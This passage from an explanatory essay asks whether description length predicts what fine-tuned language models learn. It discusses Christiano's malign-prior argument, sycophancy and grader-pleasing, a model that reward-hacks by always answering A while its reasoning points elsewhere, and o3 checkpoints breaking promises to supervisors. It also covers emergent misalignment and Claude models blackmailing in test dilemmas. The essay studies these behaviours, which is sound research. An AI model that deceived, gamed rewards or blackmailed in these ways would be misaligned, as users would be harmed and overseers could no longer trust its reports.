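The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has applied a related idea to Solomonoff's prior, which ignores how long programs take to run. A very short program might simulate a universe with simple laws for a very long time. Intelligent agents could evolve there and realise that someone is using their universe's output to make predictions. They might then predict accurately for a long time to gain influence, and give a false prediction when doing so served their aims.

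The prior gives more weight to the program that simulates these agents if it is shorter than the most direct program for the data, and past accuracy cannot distinguish the two programs until the agents deviate. In a footnote, Carlsmith describes a version in which an unlimited search for the shortest program selects a schemer of this kind.

Solomonoff's guarantee limits the number of large errors. If an honest program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor's excess loss is at most about 1,000 bits. Giving the truth a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits of loss, so the predictor can make at most about 100 errors that large while the honest program remains confident and correct. The guarantee does not take into account what each prediction is used for, so the agents could save their errors for the occasions that matter most.

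Carlsmith is sceptical that arguments about unlimited searches deserve much weight, if any, and notes that Christiano's case may differ from ordinary scheming in how the agents influence the outcome. Belrose and Pope object that no one could build Solomonoff's predictor and that neural networks are nothing like it. They also suggest that Christiano's idea inspired the current literature on scheming. A commenter disputes this, arguing that concerns about scheming predate Christiano's idea and that arguments about trained models do not involve life evolving inside a simulation.

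The strongest practical objection is running time. A network with a fixed number of layers cannot simulate the history of a universe, and even a network that writes out intermediate steps can do only a limited amount of computation. The argument would apply to trained systems only if training favoured short programs so strongly that it selected ones needing vastly more computation than a direct solution. No experiment described so far shows such a preference, and the parity results suggest that gradient training can fail to find even a short program that runs quickly.

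## Predicting how fine-tuned language models generalise

A pretrained language model can already do arithmetic, give good or bad advice, and guess what a grader would like to read. Fine-tuning mostly changes which of these abilities the model uses. The relevant description length of a rule is therefore the number of bits needed to specify it given what the model has already learned. For a familiar concept, this may be little more than the number needed to identify which concept is meant.

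Donoway and colleagues explain why a few examples can be enough to determine how a model generalises. The question "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct answers, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2", and one example may settle which kind to give. Suppose that a model gives equal weight to 1,024 rules, and that only one of them predicts the label in the first training example. That label takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to encode, even if it is just a yes or a no, and it eliminates the other 1,023 rules. But if two rules predict every label, description length predicts that the model will adopt whichever took fewer bits to specify at the start.

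### Intended behaviour and pleasing the grader

The people and programs that grade a model's answers make mistakes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, write that developers might hope that, if the feedback is nearly right, the simplest fit to it may be the intended behaviour, with the mistakes left over as noise. As support, they cite experiments by Burns and colleagues in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the weaker model's errors. The strong model corrected more after extra unsupervised training related to the task, perhaps because that training made the right concept easier to pick out.

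Harris and colleagues also explain that the hope can fail because some errors are systematic, and a simple bad habit may predict them. Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

The kind of error in the labels can determine which rule gives the shorter total description. Suppose that a grader misjudges 5% of answers and that, given the pretrained model, "answer correctly" takes 20 bits to describe and "answer as the grader would like" takes 60. If the errors are random, neither rule can predict them. Both then need 0.286 bits to encode each label, so the intended rule's total stays 40 bits shorter however much data arrives. If the errors follow a pattern that the model knows, the grader rule needs almost no bits per label, and its total becomes the shorter one after about 140 labels (40/0.286).

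The model could also keep the intended rule and add exceptions, such as "agree if the user sounds certain". If each exception adds 15 bits, the intended rule with two exceptions takes 50 bits, which is still shorter than the grader rule. With three exceptions it takes 65 bits, which is longer. So a grader with one or two systematic faults should produce a mostly honest model with a couple of bad habits. A grader with many different faults favours a model that aims for the grader's approval, because a single reference to the grader covers all the faults.

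Evaluation-conditioned training is meant to use the model's knowledge of graders. Each training prompt includes a description of whoever is judging the answer, and in deployment the prompt describes a better judge than any in training. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt stated how suggestible the judge was.

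| Training | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the judge | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The last row averages nine runs that differed only in random seed. Six learned to use the description and three stayed sycophantic. The middle rows are weak evidence that models prefer the grader's errors. If all values of s were equally likely, agreeing with a wrong answer earned the same on average as correcting it, so the reward did little to push a model with no useful information about s in either direction.

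In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted answers and then asked for unbiased ones. Labelling each training example with its slant raised the share of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%. The share was 82.0% before the slanted training, so the labels prevented just under half of the drop.

Neither experiment measured the length of a rule or made the intended behaviour the shorter rule. The method trains a model to satisfy whichever judge the prompt describes, then uses a prompt that describes a better judge. In effect, this keeps the grader rule and changes what "the grader" refers to. It works only as long as the model treats the description as true.

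### When the right answer is always A

A reward can be correct on every training example and still fit two different rules. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) studied such a case in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and always put the correct answer at A, so "solve the problem" and "choose A" earned the same reward on all 1,266 training questions. They trained ten open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families by reinforcement learning, then tested them on 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions.

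Many of the models learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the problems right, close to what guessing would give. When the answers were shuffled in training, the same model chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, but the larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate under the same reward.

An Occam prior should strongly favour "choose A" if each rule is described from scratch, since naming one of four letters takes two bits and a program that solves word problems takes far more. But "carry on solving the problems" may take almost no bits to describe relative to a model that already solves them when asked. The larger Qwen2.5 models fit this second calculation. Llama 3.1-8B fits it less well, because it could also solve most of the problems.

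A plainer explanation for the models that resisted is that training pushed them less. Mishra and colleagues used GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each question and makes those that earn more than the group's average reward more likely. If every answer in the group is right, the correctness reward has no effect. With groups of eight and independent errors, a model that is right 95% of the time would produce eight right answers on 66% of questions, compared with 17% for a model that is right 80% of the time. A stronger model would therefore be pushed less in any direction, including towards A. The order of training may matter too. In the first stage the models gave only a letter, with no reasoning, which made the problems harder to solve and choosing A an easy way to earn reward.

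Some models solved the problem in writing and then chose A anyway, a behaviour that a forecaster who had listed only "solve the problem" and "choose A" would have missed. After biased training, a judge model found that Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the correct answer but its chosen option was wrong in 66% of test problems, compared with 6% after unbiased training. A stricter check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, found this mismatch in 19% of problems after biased training. In one case the model explicitly rejected A in its reasoning and then selected it. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so training put little pressure on the model to change it. "Reason as before, then choose A" also has a short description in a code based on the starting model.

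The bias toward A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B models chose A 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% for the unbiased ones. On one question about a moral choice, a biased model picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was at A and in none when it was at B. Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. Some recovered, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions. The shuffled training questions covered only mathematics, so they were consistent with a rule that still chooses A in other subjects.

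### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

Shuffling the answers exposes a preference for A, but a preference for the grader's approval is harder to expose, because a model that seeks approval competently earns full reward on any task the grader scores. In CoinRun, moving 2% of the coins was enough to provide evidence against the rule "run right". No set of scored examples provides such evidence against "do what the grader rewards", unless the model misjudges the grader. If it doesn't, the intended rule can have a shorter two-part code than the grader rule only if the rule itself is shorter, because it can never encode the data in fewer bits.

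Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two rules by changing what models believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their test works as follows:

1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Fine-tune one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. Fine-tune the other on matching documents with the two preferences swapped.
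3. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The researchers used training to instil beliefs about a grader's preferences because a capable model that finds those preferences in its prompt may suspect a test. The models came from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

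| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log₂ odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 1.1 bits |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 6.1 bits |

Højmark and colleagues ran similar comparisons on 14 coding evaluations, some of them between pairs of authorities that did not include the grader. Preferences for the grader over users or developers tended to grow during the run, while preferences between the other authorities changed little. This makes it less likely that the late checkpoint had simply absorbed the documents better. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

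The growth may not occur in other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, ran the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. The two training runs may have differed in a relevant way, or the replication may have been too small to detect the effect.

Like Kharitonov and Chaabouni's code lengths for ambiguous sequences, the gap in the table measures a preference that training has already produced, so it doesn't show whether the model came to prefer the grader rule because it was short. The increase from 1.1 to 6.1 bits is also hard to explain with a pure Occam prior, which leaves the odds between equally successful rules unchanged. Either the training tasks contained grading errors that counted against the intended rule, or reinforcement learning strengthened one of two equally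 successful rules for some other reason.

### Varied training and general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) suggests what that other reason might be. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

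*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies such pressures with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In the simplest case, where each behaviour becomes more common in proportion to the reward it earns,

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and that these attempts receive an average reward of 0.6 while the rest receive 0.5. The covariance between the trait and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 and the average reward is 0.51, so one round of selection raises the trait's frequency from 10% to about 11.8%. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward. In the paper's toy model, a trait with no effect on reward still spread if it tended to accompany actions that received more reward. Selection could not change the frequency of a trait that appeared in none of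 the model's attempts.

If training favours shorter descriptions, more varied environments should also make reward-seeking more likely. With K environments, a separate trick for each one takes K times as many bits as a single trick, while the rule "work out what the grader rewards and do it" takes the same number of bits however many environments there are. If each trick takes 10 bits and the general rule takes 200, the general rule is shorter once there are more than 20 environments.

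Selection depends on how often training reinforces a strategy, while a two-part code measures only length. If 10,000 episodes are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 100 chances to earn reward, and a general strategy has 10,000, whether it is long or short. Because a two-part code doesn't measure frequency, it can favour a short rule that the model never tries and that reinforcement learning therefore cannot strengthen.

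*Physics of RL* and the two-part calculation also disagree about how much training diversity is enough. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it starts with a low probability, provided that training is diverse enough. When the necessary diversity is plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, the result is roughly a straight line. If the slope were one, making reward-seeking a thousand times less likely at the start would require a thousand times as much diversity. In the two-part calculation, the same drop in prior probability adds only about 10 bits to the general rule, and one more environment with a 10-bit trick makes up for it. An experiment that varied both starting probability and diversity could tell these predictions apart.

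Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists both mechanisms as reasons why a single goal might come to apply in every context. Redwood argues that training may favour reward-seekers over schemers, because a schemer needs reasoning such as "seek reward only while it serves my long-term goal", and any part of that reasoning that training never reinforces may disappear. This can happen even if the reasoning adds almost nothing to the description length, as Hubinger argues.

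### How far narrow training spreads

Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow task a model was fine-tuned on. A model that learns to write insecure code, for example, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Description length seems to explain this, because "give harmful answers" is a shorter rule than "give harmful answers about finance". If the narrow rule is 6 bits longer because it has to name one subject out of 64, an Occam prior favours the broad rule by 64 to 1.

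However, that calculation describes the behaviour from scratch. After safety training, a model already gives harmless answers on most subjects, and in a code based on that model, leaving its answers on the other subjects unchanged may take no bits. Whether the principle predicts that harm will spread or stay contained therefore depends on the code.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on narrow data sets such as risky financial advice and looked for training runs in which the harm stayed contained. In most cases, the lower a model's training loss, the worse it behaved elsewhere. They then tried 29 learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time, on one model and one data set. According to the abstract, no schedule improved behaviour elsewhere while keeping training loss similar or lower. This suggests that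 ordinary training doesn't easily find the narrow rule, but it doesn't establish that the rule has a long description. Unlike adding harmless answers on other subjects, changing the schedule adds no evidence against the broad rule.

The rule "give harmful answers" does not explain one of their results well. They fine-tuned models on answers from a chemistry forum and found broad misalignment even with the most upvoted answers, though the most downvoted answers caused more. Training on good answers does not favour a harmful rule, so part of the effect may be the loss of earlier safety training. The misalignment also varied between questions, and Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of this variation in scores from the model's activations before fine-tuning.

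Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured how unevenly harmful behaviour spreads after fine-tuning. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from one combination, and tested it on all twelve. Harm spread more readily to new subjects than to new tasks. A model that had learned to tutor badly in one subject tended to tutor badly in the others, but its critiques and summaries were less affected.

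Some tasks offer fewer opportunities for harm. A bad summary of a mathematics passage, for example, is more likely to be incoherent than dangerous. Askin and colleagues therefore repeated the test in an artificial language where every task had two coherent answers, one of which they arbitrarily called misaligned. Task similarity still mattered more than subject similarity. In a separate comparison of six tasks in this language, misalignment spread further from the tasks the model had learned best.

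After the fact, a forecaster could say that tasks have short descriptions in the model's code, and that switching to the other answer adds little length once the model has learned a task well. If harm had followed subjects instead, the forecaster could have said that subjects had the short descriptions. Harmless examples from almost any one combination also brought the misalignment rate close to zero. This fits a short, broad rule that a few counterexamples can rule out, but it fits a return to the model's earlier behaviour equally well.

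The wording of the data can matter as much as its content. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that rewriting advice-seeking examples as coding examples, or the reverse, sharply reduced the spread of misalignment, even though the content stayed the same. The researchers also looked for directions in the models' activations that correspond to misalignment. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced misalignment, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code increased it. A single internal mechanism for harmful behaviour would not produce this pattern, so the broad rule may be several different rules.

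#### A geometric account

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, explain without mentioning rules how fine-tuning affects a model's outputs on inputs outside the fine-tuning data. Gradient training moves the model's weights in directions that change its outputs on the fine-tuning examples. Its outputs on other inputs also change if the same directions affect them.

The simplest case is a model whose output is the inner product of its weights and the input. If training has to raise the output on one input of length 1 by r, gradient descent makes the smallest weight change that achieves this, which is r times the input. The output on another input of length 1 then changes by r times the cosine of the angle between the two inputs, so if the cosine is 0.6, it changes by 60% as much.

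For more general models and a small number of examples, Awasthi and colleagues prove that, apart from factors that depend on the model's smoothness and conditioning,

average squared change elsewhere ≥ constant × γ² × average squared change on the examples

where γ measures how strongly the directions used in fine-tuning affect the other inputs. Small weight changes therefore don't prevent spillover. In their experiments on linear and simple non-linear models, γ tracked the spillover well and the distance between inputs did not. The bound weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, because γ depends on the least affected direction. It also says nothing about whether the changed outputs are harmful.

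The linear case can be restated in terms of description length in the same way as the projections that approximate Brown and Young's maze agents. In a code whose length grows with the squared size of the weight change, the change that also alters behaviour outside the training examples has the shortest description, and a change confined to those examples has a longer one. Such a code may rank two rules quite differently from one that counts words or lines of a program.

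#### Teaching reasons

Good behaviour does not always spread as easily. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from blackmailing people or sabotaging work in fictional dilemmas. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its ethics and values more often, the rate fell to about 3%.

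Plausibly, the plain transcripts fit several rules equally well. If an assistant finishes its task without ever considering blackmail, it may be acting on principle or may not have noticed the opportunity. Stating the assistant's reasons makes it less likely that it simply missed the opportunity. The quality of the answers also mattered, so the stated reasons may not explain the whole effect.

The most efficient data consisted of conversations, quite unlike the test, in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

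Kutasov and colleagues suggest that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it about AI characters, many of whom behave badly in fiction. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had another name. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories of admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In terms of a two-part code, the documents and stories shortened the description of good behaviour before the model was trained on any examples of it. But *Teaching Claude Why* uses "prior" to mean a set of expectations about how AIs behave, and no one assigned those expectations description lengths.

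### The missing measurement

Unlike Marty and colleagues' work on image features, none of these studies of fine-tuned language models measured the description lengths of rival rules and then predicted which rule the model would learn. Description length fits several of the results, but only after the fact and with a code chosen to suit them.

The measurement looks feasible for emergent misalignment. A researcher could build two data sets, one with harmful answers on every subject and one with harmful answers on finance and harmless answers on everything else. The excess description length of each, measured from the model before fine-tuning, would show which rule the model learns more easily. The comparison should cover several starting models. If the broad rule had the lower excess description length in models where harm later spread, and the higher in those where it stayed within finance,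 description length would have correctly predicted how the models generalised.

For reward-seeking, the two data sets would need tasks on which the answer the grader scores highest differs from the one the user wants. One set would contain the grader's preferred answers and the other the user's. As with the imitation test for CoinRun, this would only approximate learning from reward. The description lengths would also have to be measured at several checkpoints of the same run, because the o3 results suggest that whatever favours the grader changes during training.
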